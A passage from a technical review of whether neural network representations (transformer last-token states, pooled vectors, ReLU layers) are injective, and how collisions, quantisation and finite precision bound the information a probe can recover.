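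The condition on positions is more restrictive. Llama-3 and many other current models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares instead of adding a position vector to the token. Without a special start token, a one-token text and a text that repeats that token then have the same last-token state for every θ, because attention averages identical vectors. A start token removes this collision, but the separating construction would still have to be redone for rotary models.

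Standard initialisation doesn't quite meet the density condition either. Software usually sets the scales in layer normalisation to exactly 1 and the shifts to exactly 0, so these parameters have no density. This is harmless at initialisation, because the parameter settings that give different texts different vectors also work with those values. But the training half of the proof needs a density over all parameters. Adding a little random noise to the scales and shifts would provide one.

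The assumption of exact arithmetic matters because a computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, and any finite set has measure zero. A theorem that holds outside a set of measure zero therefore cannot by itself guarantee anything about stored weights.

### Does the text length have to be limited?

Injectivity with probability one doesn't require a maximum text length, provided that for each pair of texts, some parameter setting gives them different vectors. Even without a limit, there are only countably many pairs, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, restricts his theorems to finite sets of texts and remarks that infinite sets would require additional assumptions. Without a length limit, however, robustness fails but injectivity can still hold.

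The map from whole-number points (x, y) to x + θ·y, where θ is a random real number, illustrates this. Two points collide only if θ is a ratio of whole numbers, which has probability zero. But every interval contains such ratios, so an arbitrarily small change in θ can create a collision. If x and y can only range from 1 to 100, only finitely many values of θ cause collisions. For any other θ, the margin (the smallest distance between two outputs) is positive, so θ can change slightly without causing a collision.

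If a transformer accepts texts of any length and its position vectors are bounded, the margin is zero. Layer normalisation limits the size of the vectors that enter attention and the feed-forward layers, so each block can add only a bounded amount. All last-token states therefore lie in a bounded region, and infinitely many points in such a region can't all be at least some fixed distance apart. A maximum length guarantees a positive margin, but the theorem doesn't provide a lower bound for it. A small margin doesn't affect the mutual information, but it can make the vectors harder for a real probe to tell apart.

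### All the vectors together, or one vector at one layer

An earlier proof covers a weaker kind of injectivity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) assumed injectivity in a theorem about matching networks to algorithms. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, that paper proves that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely gives different texts different matrices of hidden states, with one row per token. If two texts differ at some position, the rows for that position differ.

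For untrained networks, this almost surely gives the equality in Pimentel and colleagues' Theorem 1, but not the stronger equality for a single vector, because "blind" could still have the same vector in "love is blind" and "greed is blind". Nikolaou and colleagues prove the stronger equality for the vector at the last position, in both untrained and trained networks.

Their theorem is about the last layer, however, while probes often use a middle one. The network computes the last token's final state from the whole matrix of token states at any earlier layer, so if different texts always have different final states, they must also have different matrices at each earlier layer. But two texts could still have the same last-token state at layer 6, for example, if the difference between them reached the final layer through other positions.

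Von Strauss therefore treats each layer separately. For a given layer, he collects all parameter settings under which at least two texts have the same last-token state, and he proves that there are only two possibilities:

- Some pair of texts collides under every setting, so the layer is never injective.
- The settings with collisions have measure zero, and any setting without them stays free of them under small enough changes to the parameters.

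At the embedding layer, the vector at the last position depends only on the last token and its position, so two texts of the same length that end in the same token get the same vector whatever the network's parameters. The construction by Nikolaou and colleagues rules this out from the first block onwards for the networks they define, because their attention head separates the texts in the first block and later blocks pass the difference on. For these networks, the true mutual information between the last-token state and a property is therefore the same at every layer after the embeddings, and training does not change it.

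For training, von Strauss allows any update rule that is non-singular, meaning that the set of points it sends into any given set of measure zero also has measure zero. He includes the optimiser Adam, but the Jacobian he gives as the reason, I − η∇²L, is that of plain gradient descent. Adam's Jacobian has further terms because Adam also divides each coordinate of the step by a running average of past gradient sizes. A smooth loss doesn't guarantee a non-singular update either. For example, gradient descent with step size 1 on the loss θ²/2 moves every starting point to 0. Non-singularity therefore has to be checked for each network and optimiser, and Nikolaou and colleagues check it only for plain gradient descent.

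### Cases outside the proofs

Von Strauss's formal results don't cover ReLU, though he expects a similar treatment to work. A short argument supports this at initialisation. For two given texts, each ReLU unit is either on or off at each position, so there are finitely many patterns, and the network is analytic for each one. The parameter setting that separates the two texts works for every pattern, because it switches off the feed-forward layers that contain the ReLU units. The parameters that give both texts the same vector therefore lie within finitely many sets of measure zero. The one-weight ReLU network fails because, unlike a transformer, it has no path around its activation function. Extending the result to training would require the same case-by-case treatment of every update, which neither paper provides.

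In **mixture-of-experts models**, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Nikolaou and colleagues say their result covers several of these models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, because their activation functions are analytic. But their formal definition of a transformer has no router, and choosing the highest-scoring experts makes the output jump when the ranking changes. The argument for ReLU also works for these models at initialisation, with choices of experts in place of on-off patterns, but again it does not cover training.

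Von Strauss excludes low-precision updates and updates that clip weights or gradients. Clipping weights can destroy injectivity. Suppose a training procedure sets every weight above 1 to 1. If all coordinates of two tokens' embeddings are above 1, their embeddings become identical, and the network can no longer tell the tokens apart. Under Gaussian initialisation this is very unlikely, but its probability isn't zero. Clipping gradients is less drastic because it only shortens long steps, so networks with different weights can remain different. That such an update is non-singular would still need to be proved.

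Pimentel and colleagues made their assumption about BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each position. Much of the proof carries over to BERT. Nikolaou and colleagues show that attention without the left-to-right restriction is also analytic, and BERT uses GELU and learned position vectors. But the proof lacks the separating setting for BERT, which would have to work for every pair of words in every pair of sentences, including the same word at the same position in sentences of different lengths. BERT also applies layer normalisation after adding each block's output to its input, so a block with zero weights does not pass every vector on unchanged. Starting with an attention head that finds the first difference on either side of the word seems feasible, but neither proof includes this step. For words that BERT splits into pieces, the average of the pieces' vectors would need a separate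 argument.

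## For which representations does the assumption fail by construction?

In a left-to-right language model, "love" has the same vector in "love is blind" as in "love him", although it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. The model computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, and nothing comes before "love" in either text. The two vectors are therefore equal under every parameter setting. This is the first of von Strauss's two possibilities, and the measure-zero argument does not apply to it.

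Assumption 1 requires word vectors to differ whenever their sentences differ. Pimentel and colleagues wrote it for BERT, where a word's vector also depends on the words to its right. The assumption is false as written for left-to-right models, because two sentences that begin with the same words give those words the same vectors.

### What a left-to-right vector holds

The vector at position i is also the last-token state of a shorter text, the one that stops at position i. The theorem about last-token states therefore applies to it. In the networks that the theorem covers, different beginnings almost surely get different vectors, and

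I(T;R) = I(T;S≤i)

where S≤i is the text up to and including position i. The loss is whatever the rest of the text would add about T.

Suppose "love him" joins the four sentences about love from earlier, and all five are equally likely. Two of the five tags are now nouns and three are verbs, so H(T) is 0.97 bits. "Love is blind" and "love him" share a vector that occurs 40% of the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty about the tag. The vector of "love" therefore holds 0.57 bits about the tag, and no probe can recover the other 0.4 bits. The vector from an injective BERT would hold all 0.97 bits.

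Much of the theory still holds for left-to-right models. The text up to position i includes the word at position i, so the true gain over the word's identity still can't be negative. The last vector almost surely determines the whole text, so all the vectors together hold as much information as the text does. But the true gain is no longer the same for every network. It is I(T;S|W) for an injective model that reads in both directions and I(T;S≤i|W) for a left-to-right one. If BERT beats a left-to-right model at part-of-speech tagging, part of the difference may come from information that the left-to-right model's vectors cannot contain.

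A probe for dependency labels receives the vectors of two words, and the later word's vector covers the text up to its position. The pair therefore contains I(T; text up to the later word), which is often enough to determine the label.

### Texts that always share a vector

The same reasoning applies to any representation that depends on the text S only through a coarser version, c(S). If different values of c(S) get different vectors, then I(T;R) = I(T;c(S)).

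| Representation | c(S) | Two texts that share a vector |
|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | The word | "love is blind" and "they love music", at "love" |
| Word embedding plus position vector | The word and its position | "love is blind" and "love him", at "love" |
| Sum of word embeddings | How often each word occurs | "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" |
| Average of word embeddings | Each word's share of the text | "very good" and "very good very good" |
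| Any vector from a model with an uncased tokeniser | The text in lower case | "Polish the table" and "polish the table" |
| Any vector from a model that cuts texts at 512 tokens | The first 512 tokens | Two long reviews that differ only in their last line |
| The top predicted token | That token | Any two texts with the same prediction |

The difference between the first two rows matters for baselines. As Pimentel and colleagues note, researchers commonly compare a probe's results on a representation with its results on the input layer. In BERT and GPT-2, that layer adds a position vector to each word's embedding. In the original four sentences, "love" comes first or fourth when it is a noun and second when it is a verb. The word alone holds no information about its tag in these sentences, but the word and its position together hold the full bit. A gain over such a baseline therefore measures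 what the context adds to the word and its position together, which can be much less than what it adds to the word alone.

If the word vectors are random draws from a continuous distribution, the sums and averages almost surely lose nothing else. Two texts with different word counts have the same sum only if some combination of the word vectors, with integer coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. Each such equality has probability zero, and there are countably many of them, so the sum almost surely determines the counts, even if the vectors have a single coordinate. The same argument with fractional coefficients shows that the average almost surely determines each word's share of the text.

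A tokeniser that maps different words to the same token has the same effect as giving those words identical embeddings, which Nikolaou and colleagues list among the failures that someone could create deliberately. Lower-casing German text, for example, merges "Essen", the noun meaning food, with "essen", the verb "to eat". This removes whatever information the capital would add to the rest of the sentence, so nothing is lost when the other words already determine the part-of-speech tag.

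Some models lose distant text even when the input is not truncated. If each layer's attention reaches back at most w tokens, then L layers reach back at most L × w tokens, and text before that has no effect on the vector.

In the last row, the loss happens after the network has computed its final state. A model with a 128,000-token vocabulary has 128,000 possible top predictions, so the top prediction carries at most 17 bits of information. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different 50-token Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" whatever the passage, so the top prediction provides no information about which passage came first. But the last-token states all differed, and the smallest distance between any two in the final layer was 3.5 in Mistral-7B, 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini.

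The full list of next-token probabilities would preserve far more information about the final state than the top token alone. A linear map turns the final state into one score per vocabulary item, and the vocabulary usually has many more items than the state has coordinates. For typical weights, different final states therefore produce different probabilities.

### Averages of contextual vectors

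Averaging can preserve word order if each vector depends on its context. "Dog" can have different vectors in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so the averages can differ. If the vectors are analytic functions of the parameters, so is their average. Finding one parameter setting that gives two texts different averages is therefore enough to show that their averages differ for almost all settings.

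In *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) study when a sum f(x₁) + … + f(xₖ), where f is a network layer, determines its inputs up to their order. If the activation function is analytic and not a polynomial, and the inputs come from a countable set, a layer with random parameters and a single output almost surely gives a different sum for each collection of inputs up to any fixed size.

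This suggests a proof for left-to-right models. Each prefix of a text almost surely has its own vector, and the set of prefixes determines the text. The last feed-forward layer therefore receives different collections of vectors for different texts, and suitable weights there should make the averages differ. The part of the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues about training would still apply, because it shows that the parameters' distribution still has a density after training, whichever set of measure zero is involved. Neither paper gives this proof, and a normalisation step between the last block and the average would need separate treatment.

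However, Amir and colleagues prove that no finite layer of ReLU units can separate all such collections when the inputs are, for example, whole numbers. Beyond some number N, every unit's output follows a straight line, so its outputs for {N, N+3} and {N+1, N+2} have the same sum. Amir and colleagues also tested graph networks, which sum over each node's neighbours, on 600 graphs. With one feature per node, networks using any of three analytic activation functions matched a standard test for telling graphs apart on every graph. ReLU networks failed on 17 graphs with one feature per node and on none with 100.

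Averages of contextual vectors can still come very close together. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure this with the score

(1 − d_μ) × d_Σ

Here d_μ is the distance between the averages of two texts' token vectors, and d_Σ is the distance between the covariance matrices of those vectors, both scaled from 0 to 1. The score is high when the averages nearly agree but the token vectors are spread around them differently. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT's mean score was 0.396, while three text encoders fine-tuned from BERT scored 0.193, 0.029 and 0.018. However, an encoder fine-tuned from the smaller model MiniLM scored 0.313, higher than MiniLM's own 0.242.

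A low score isn't evidence of injectivity. With static word embeddings, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average and covariance, so they collide exactly but score 0. Hara and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned encoders' low scores to token vectors that cluster tightly within each text. Tight clusters make d_Σ small however close the averages are.

### ReLU layers and max-pooling

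With ReLU, two inputs can collide under many settings of the weights but not all, as in the one-weight network. This case falls between von Strauss's two possibilities. It matters most for image networks, because many of them use ReLU and researchers often treat images as points in a continuous space.

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala et al., 2020) shows that a ReLU layer with n inputs, m outputs and no bias terms cannot be injective on the whole input space unless m is at least 2n. Near a given input, only the units with positive outputs respond to small changes, so at least n units must be active for the output to reflect every possible change. A unit that is active for x is off for −x, so these two inputs need separate sets of n active units. Exactly 2n outputs can be enough. For example, if the outputs are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), subtracting the second from the first gives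 back x.

Random weights need more outputs because every direction must have enough active units, even the direction with the fewest. Puthawala and colleagues showed that Gaussian weights require between about 3.4 and 10.5 outputs per input. A later conjecture put the threshold at 8.34, but Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, used methods from statistical physics to predict about 6.7. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that a sharp threshold exists. As the layer grows, the probability of injectivity tends to zero below the threshold and to one above it. The proof shows that the threshold is at least 4 and below 7, and numerical calculations give about 6.698.

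When only k units are active and k is less than n, the output gives k linear combinations of the input and shows which units are active. I(T;R) is then the information about T in those combinations and the pattern of active units.

These thresholds are far stricter than probing requires, because a probe's dataset contains finitely many inputs. In a random layer without bias terms, two given inputs almost surely collide only if every unit is off for both. Each unit is off for both with probability at most ½, so a layer with 100 units merges a given pair with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Even for a million inputs, the probability of any collision is below 10⁻¹⁸, regardless of the inputs' dimension. This bound may not hold after training, which can switch units off for many inputs at once.

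Max-pooling replaces each small block of values with its largest. The blocks (3, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 1) both become 3, so the position of the maximum and the other values can't be recovered from the output. I(T;R) is then the information about T in the maxima. If two images differ only in values that are not the largest in their blocks, they have the same output, and usually still do after small changes to the weights. In a layer with many filters, however, this condition must hold for every filter's output.

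### How much of its input can a decoder recover from a layer?

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* measures the loss at individual layers of nine convolutional image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to successive small patches of its input. At each layer, the researchers took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output for it. They scored the decoder on 8,000 other images by R², the share of the patches' variance that it recovered.

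Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² started close to 1 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and ended at 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0.

Compression predicted R² more consistently than depth did. Four layers in one stage of ResNet50 each reduce a patch of 1,152 numbers to 128, a ninefold reduction, but their R² scores were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The patches entering the second layer vary in fewer directions. Capturing 98% of their variance took 3.5 times as many directions as the layer has outputs, compared with 6.8 to 7.6 times as many for the other three layers.

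The study also compared trained weights with random ones, adding four networks trained on smaller image collections. Trained weights preserved less of the patch on average than random ones in 10 of the 13 models. Adjusting the random weights to produce the same share of active outputs as the trained weights lowered R² in all 13, as one would expect if ReLU discards part of the input by setting values to zero.

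None of this shows that different images get the same representation, because R² depends on the decoder. The earlier map from whole-number points (x, y) to x + √2·y is injective, but if x and y are independent and equally variable, the best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5. In layers that compress their input, wider decoders kept recovering more, and the study treats R² there as a lower bound. The study decodes each patch from the output at a single location. Neighbouring outputs also depend on parts of that patch, so a layer can score poorly on single patches even if its full output determines its full input.

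### Neural collapse

Training a classifier can push the representations of different inputs together. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues reported that the last-layer vectors of training examples tend to gather around one point for each class, a pattern called neural collapse. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, describes a later result that, for one loss function that compares examples with one another, the best possible solution gives all examples of a class exactly the same vector. The class vectors have equal lengths and are equally far apart, so three classes would form an equilateral triangle around the origin.

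At that point the vector depends only on the class C, and I(T;R) = I(T;C). With 1,000 equally common classes, the vector holds at most 9.97 bits about any property. It keeps all the information about the class, but its information about the colour of a photographed car, for example, is limited to what can be inferred from the class. Pereg points out that a decoder of any architecture must then give the same output for every input in a class, so the vectors are inadequate for predicting quantities that vary within a class. Clusters that have not fully collapsed may still keep enough variation to predict these quantities.

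Finite training can approach full collapse without reaching it. As long as different inputs have different vectors, however close together, I(T;R) equals I(T;S). It drops to I(T;C) only in the limit of full collapse. Under the conditions of the theorem for transformers, exact collapse after finitely many training steps has probability zero. The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU networks common in image classification, where different inputs can still map to exactly the same vector.

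## Does the assumption survive finite precision?

Rounding removes the property the proofs depend on. In exact arithmetic, a random weight has probability zero of making two texts collide, but with rounding, a whole range of weights can make them collide. The one-weight network from earlier, which multiplies its input by θ and applies GELU, gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same output only at θ = 0 and θ ≈ −0.515. If a computer rounds the outputs to one decimal place, every θ between −0.05 and 0.04 gives zero for both inputs. A weight drawn from a standard Gaussian falls in that range about 3.6% of the time.

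The stored weights are a problem too, because they lie on a finite grid, which has measure zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing on sets of measure zero. Von Strauss notes that every training update on such a grid is singular in the strict sense, so the argument about training doesn't carry over either. Only counting and experiments can show whether real models have collisions.

### How many texts fit into one vector?

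Rounding alone doesn't force BERT-base or multilingual BERT to give two different texts the same vector. BERT-base computes vectors of 768 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits at 32 bits per number. Its vocabulary has 30,522 word pieces, so each piece takes about 14.9 bits to specify, and its longest input is 512 pieces. About 7,600 bits are therefore enough to give every possible input its own number. Multilingual BERT, with a vocabulary of about 120,000 pieces, needs about 8,600.

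The assumption can fail for larger models that accept longer inputs. Llama-3.1-8B computes vectors of 4,096 numbers and usually runs at 16 bits per number, so each vector has 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens, each token takes 16.97 bits. A text of 3,862 tokens takes 65,533 bits and still fits, but there are more texts of 3,863 tokens than possible vectors, so some of them must share a last-token state, whatever the weights are. The model accepts inputs of about 131,000 tokens, which would take 2.2 million bits.

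This is little evidence that texts in a probing dataset share vectors. Counting doesn't show which of those strings collide, and nearly all of them are random token sequences that nobody will ever write. Numbering a million texts takes only 20 bits, so there are more than enough possible vectors for each text in a dataset of that size to have its own.

Real text is also far more predictable than random tokens. If it carries about 3 bits per token, typical texts of up to about 21,800 tokens would fit into 65,536 bits. At book length, the last-token state could not identify every text that people might plausibly write, even if no two texts in any existing dataset collided. It could still hold all the information about a property that depends on a few words.

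### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, two large web and mixed collections, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. The paper's abstract mentions six models, but the results for this test cover ten, from TinyStories-33M to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They found no collision at any layer. Four of the models had these smallest distances between any two states:

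| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Two states counted as colliding if each coordinate agreed to within about one part in 100,000, which is slightly looser than exact equality. The paper gives the minimum last-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B as 0.620 in one place and 1.274 in another, but both values are far from zero.

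The distances grow with depth partly because the states get longer in later layers. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states at each layer, the ratio stayed roughly constant through the network.

His own search used 100,000 film reviews and web texts, and Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. He counted a collision only when two stored vectors were identical bit for bit. He calls bf16 full precision, but it is a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so his test applies to numbers as coarse as those in many deployed models. He found no collisions at any layer.

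Rounding a vector to bf16 moves it by at most 0.4% of its length. A single rounding can therefore merge two vectors of similar length only if the distance between them is at most about 0.8% of that length. Von Strauss measured the distance from each text's state to its nearest neighbour. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the 1st percentile of these distances was about 20% of the states' average length and showed no systematic change during training.

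### What a random sample can miss

A search over random pairs mostly compares texts that have little in common. If each of a trillion texts collided with 100 others, a random pair would collide with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and a search of 5 billion pairs would find no collisions about 60% of the time, even though every text shared its vector with others. Von Strauss makes the same point more cautiously, writing that his sample supports injectivity on the full set of texts but doesn't prove it.

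The pairs most likely to collide are near-duplicates. When Nikolaou and colleagues inspected the closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they found pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end. In one Mistral pair, the texts differed by a single line break, and their final states were 1.146 apart.

They therefore ran a second search, in which they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts with the smallest distances and compared the results. They report no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten texts. But GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give only about 12.6 billion pairs in total if they compared continuations of the same text.

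This search is larger than the first but easier to pass, because texts that share a beginning and differ in their last token are the easy case of the injectivity proof. The 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about the quick brown fox, test the harder case, in which texts differ earlier but end the same way. Their final states were well apart, but in Mistral-7B's first layer the smallest distance was only 0.012.

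### How much rounding can a set of states tolerate?

The margin m, the smallest distance between the states of any two texts in a set, determines how large errors can be before two states could become identical. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet, because any two together move less than the distance between them. If errors can be larger than m/2, the two closest states can both move to the point halfway between them. Von Strauss concludes that the largest safe error is exactly half the margin.

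Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, is one source of such errors. Suppose a quantiser rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step δ. Each coordinate moves by at most δ/2, so a vector of d coordinates moves by at most √d × δ/2. No collision can occur if this is less than m/2, that is, if

δ < m / √d

Von Strauss applied this condition to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where √d is 64. He stored the last-token states, then rounded copies of them to 8 or 4 bits per number. He chose the step at each layer so that the available values covered the layer's largest coordinate, R. With b bits, the step is 2R/(2ᵇ − 1). The condition guarantees safety at 8 bits if R is below about 2m, and at 4 bits if R is below about m/8.

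He found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. These pairs could involve as many as 3,426 texts, if no text appears in more than one pair, or far fewer, since a single group of 59 texts with the same vector makes 1,711 pairs.

He reports that the inequality holds in layers without collisions and fails in the deep layers where they appear. This agreement is less exact than it sounds, because the margins he compares with R come from a plot of the 1st percentile of nearest-neighbour distances, which can be much larger than the true minimum. The inequality is also only a sufficient condition for avoiding collisions, so a layer can violate it without having any.

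A likely cause of the 4-bit collisions is the way the quantiser sets its step. If a few coordinates are very large, the step becomes so coarse that most of the others round to zero. Von Strauss acknowledges that outliers may inflate the step and that a more careful quantiser could reduce the damage. Lack of room is not the cause, because a vector of 4,096 numbers at 4 bits has 16,384 bits. That is enough to give every text of up to 965 tokens a distinct vector, and the experiments used texts of around 512 tokens.

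He also counted near-collisions, pairs whose states are within a small fixed distance of each other. In bf16, they appeared only in the early layers and only at the loosest tolerance, 0.01. After 4-bit rounding, they appeared throughout the network and became much more common in its last third.

### Quantised weights are a different case

Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network that still computes its activations at the usual precision, so different texts can get different states as easily as before. Rounding the activations, however, can make two distinct states identical.

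Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 and 8 bits and found no collisions. They measured these smallest distances in the last layer:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 32-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.281 | 6.597 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.748 | 2.692 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.368 | 20.956 | 8.780 |

The paper claims that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance, but its own figures show this in only four of the six cases. In the other two, the distance grows by 54% to 79%. Larger distances don't necessarily mean better separation, since the rounded weights may also have made the state vectors longer. Two bigger models with 4-bit weights, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, also had no collisions, with smallest last-layer distances of 8.759 and 3.975.

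The two papers therefore don't contradict each other about 4-bit models. Von Strauss's experiment also doesn't show what happens when a model rounds its activations while it runs. He rounded stored copies of the activations, so no layer received rounded input from the layer before. In a running model, errors would build up from layer to layer. But a collision between two last-token states could also disappear at the next layer, because that layer also uses the states at earlier positions.

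### Recovering a text from its states

Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed texts from the states they produced, one token at a time from left to right. At each position, their algorithm tries possible next tokens, computes the state each would produce, and keeps the token whose state matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 texts tested, each 20 tokens long and some made of random tokens. On each of two larger models with 4-bit weights, it exactly recovered all 50 ten-token texts tested.

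The algorithm uses the state at every position, whereas the theorem is about the last one. At each step, the algorithm only has to distinguish texts that differ only in their last token, which is again the easy case. If it had only the last state, it would have to consider all texts at once, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the final state is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work.

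The experiment is good evidence that all the states together identify the text. It doesn't test whether a single vector is enough to identify it, and the interpretation of most probes depends on that.

### Long runs of the same token

The strongest evidence against injectivity in practice comes from long, repetitive texts. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They prove that if information about position fades with distance, the two final states get arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, which they call representational collapse.

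Rounding can make an attention head's output identical for two different texts because attention computes a weighted average, and one more item changes the average of many items very little. Suppose a head attends equally to all n tokens of a text and reads the value 1 from each token except the last, from which it reads 2. The average is 1 + 1/n. If the last token is repeated, the average is 1 + 2/(n + 1). In exact arithmetic, these differ for every n above 1. In bf16, the first number after 1 is 1 + 1/128, and anything between 1 and 1 + 1/256 rounds to 1. From 512 tokens on, both averages therefore round to 1, and the head's output is the same for both texts.

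Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Google's Gemma 7B. They asked it how many ones a sequence contained and compared the final states for sequences that differed by a single 1. At about 50 digits, the largest difference in any coordinate was already close to the limit of machine precision. When the other digits were random, the difference also shrank with length, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

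They also asked Gemini 1.5, a larger Google model, for the last digit of a long string of ones followed by a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". A hint that the digit might not be a one helped considerably, so the zero could still be retrieved from the input as a whole. The answers alone don't show that any two states were identical.

These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, which sets no minimum distance, and with the searches, because a random sample of web texts contains few pairs that differ by one digit in a long run of digits. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance in GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B rises with text length for short texts and then levels off, but they measured it over random samples of this kind.

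Von Strauss reports one measure that does get worse with length. His co-Lipschitz estimate divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the texts differ, and takes the 1st percentile over 50,000 random pairs. It tended to fall as texts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, which he interprets as the network contracting hard pairs more strongly in long contexts. The division alone could produce much of this fall, because two random texts differ at almost every position, so the denominator grows with length even when the distance between the states stays the same. The nearest-neighbour distances, which are not divided this way, were fairly stable.

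Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models use sinks to limit how much the tokens mix, which helps keep their states apart in long texts. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), the sink's share of attention in Llama 3 is stable up to the training length of about 8,000 tokens and then falls towards zero. If sinks do keep states apart, states should move closer together beyond that length.

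Collapse also depends on the attention function. Softmax gives every token some weight, so if the attention scores are bounded, each token's weight shrinks as the text grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. It constructs an example of the repeated-token problem in which the two states stay more than a fixed distance apart at every length. This shows that collapse can be avoided, but not that a trained model would avoid it.

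At extreme lengths, positions become hard to represent. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) points out that around a million tokens, the angles used in rotary encoding can exceed the resolution of 32-bit numbers. Just below a million, a 32-bit number can store an angle only to the nearest 1/16 of a radian.

### Distinct states and usable margins

Even when no two states collide, the margin between them can be too small for a probe to use. Suppose two texts have different tags, and a linear probe has to give a noun probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Its log-odds must change by 4.4 between the two states. The smallest last-layer distance in the table for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.620, which requires a weight vector of length at least about 7. The smallest first-layer distance is 0.001, which requires a length of at least about 4,400. Such a probe would also magnify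 every rounding error by that factor, and the usual penalties on large weights would keep training from reaching it.

A larger probe won't necessarily do better. In Badger's reconstruction experiment, the small transformers had vectors of 512 numbers, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits each. Their vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens takes 13 bits per token, so 6,656 bits would identify any of the 512-token texts. The decoder was also a transformer, usually the same size as the model it decoded, and it reached 5.0% accuracy when the encoder had been trained to predict the next token. When Badger instead trained the encoder to preserve its input, froze it, and trained a new decoder in the same way, accuracy rose to 33.5%.

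## How should a probe result be read when the assumption fails?

A collision loses information only about the texts that collide. The total loss is I(T;S|R), the information about T that the text would still add to the vector, and it is an average over vectors:

I(T;S|R) = Σ p(r) · I(T;S|R=r)

If only one text produces the vector r, its term is zero, because the vector already identifies the text. If several texts share r, the text can add at most the uncertainty about T that remains, which never exceeds log₂|T| bits, where |T| is the number of values T can take. Therefore

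I(T;S) − I(T;R) ≤ P × log₂|T|

where P is the total probability of all texts that share their vector with another text.

Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags, so a collision can lose at most log₂ 17, or about 4.09, bits of information about a tag. If colliding texts have a total probability of one in a million, the average loss is at most 0.000004 bits. The best BERT probe for English left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, more than 50,000 times as much.

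The number of texts that share a vector sets a second limit. If k texts share it, knowing which one occurred provides at most log₂ k bits beyond the vector, so the text can't add more than that about any property. *On the Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (2011) gives a similar bound for signal-processing devices, based on how many inputs produce the same output.

### Harmless and harmful collisions

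The first bound can be exact, as the example of the four sentences about love shows. If a noun sentence and a verb sentence collide, P is ½ and there are two tags, so the bound and the actual loss are both half a bit.

When the two noun sentences collide, the bound is still half a bit, but no information about the tag is missing. The exact cost of a shared vector is

I(T;S|R=r) = H(T|R=r) − Σ p(s|r) H(T|S=s)

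When several texts share a vector, the label information lost is the entropy of their mixed labels minus the average entropy of each text's own labels. The loss is zero exactly when the texts all have the same label distribution. If 99% of a vector's occurrences are nouns and 1% are verbs, the loss is 0.08 bits per occurrence. The loss can also be small when the labels are already uncertain given the text. If annotators call a word a noun 70% of the time in one text and 30% of the time in another, equally common text, merging the two loses only 0.12 bits per occurrence.

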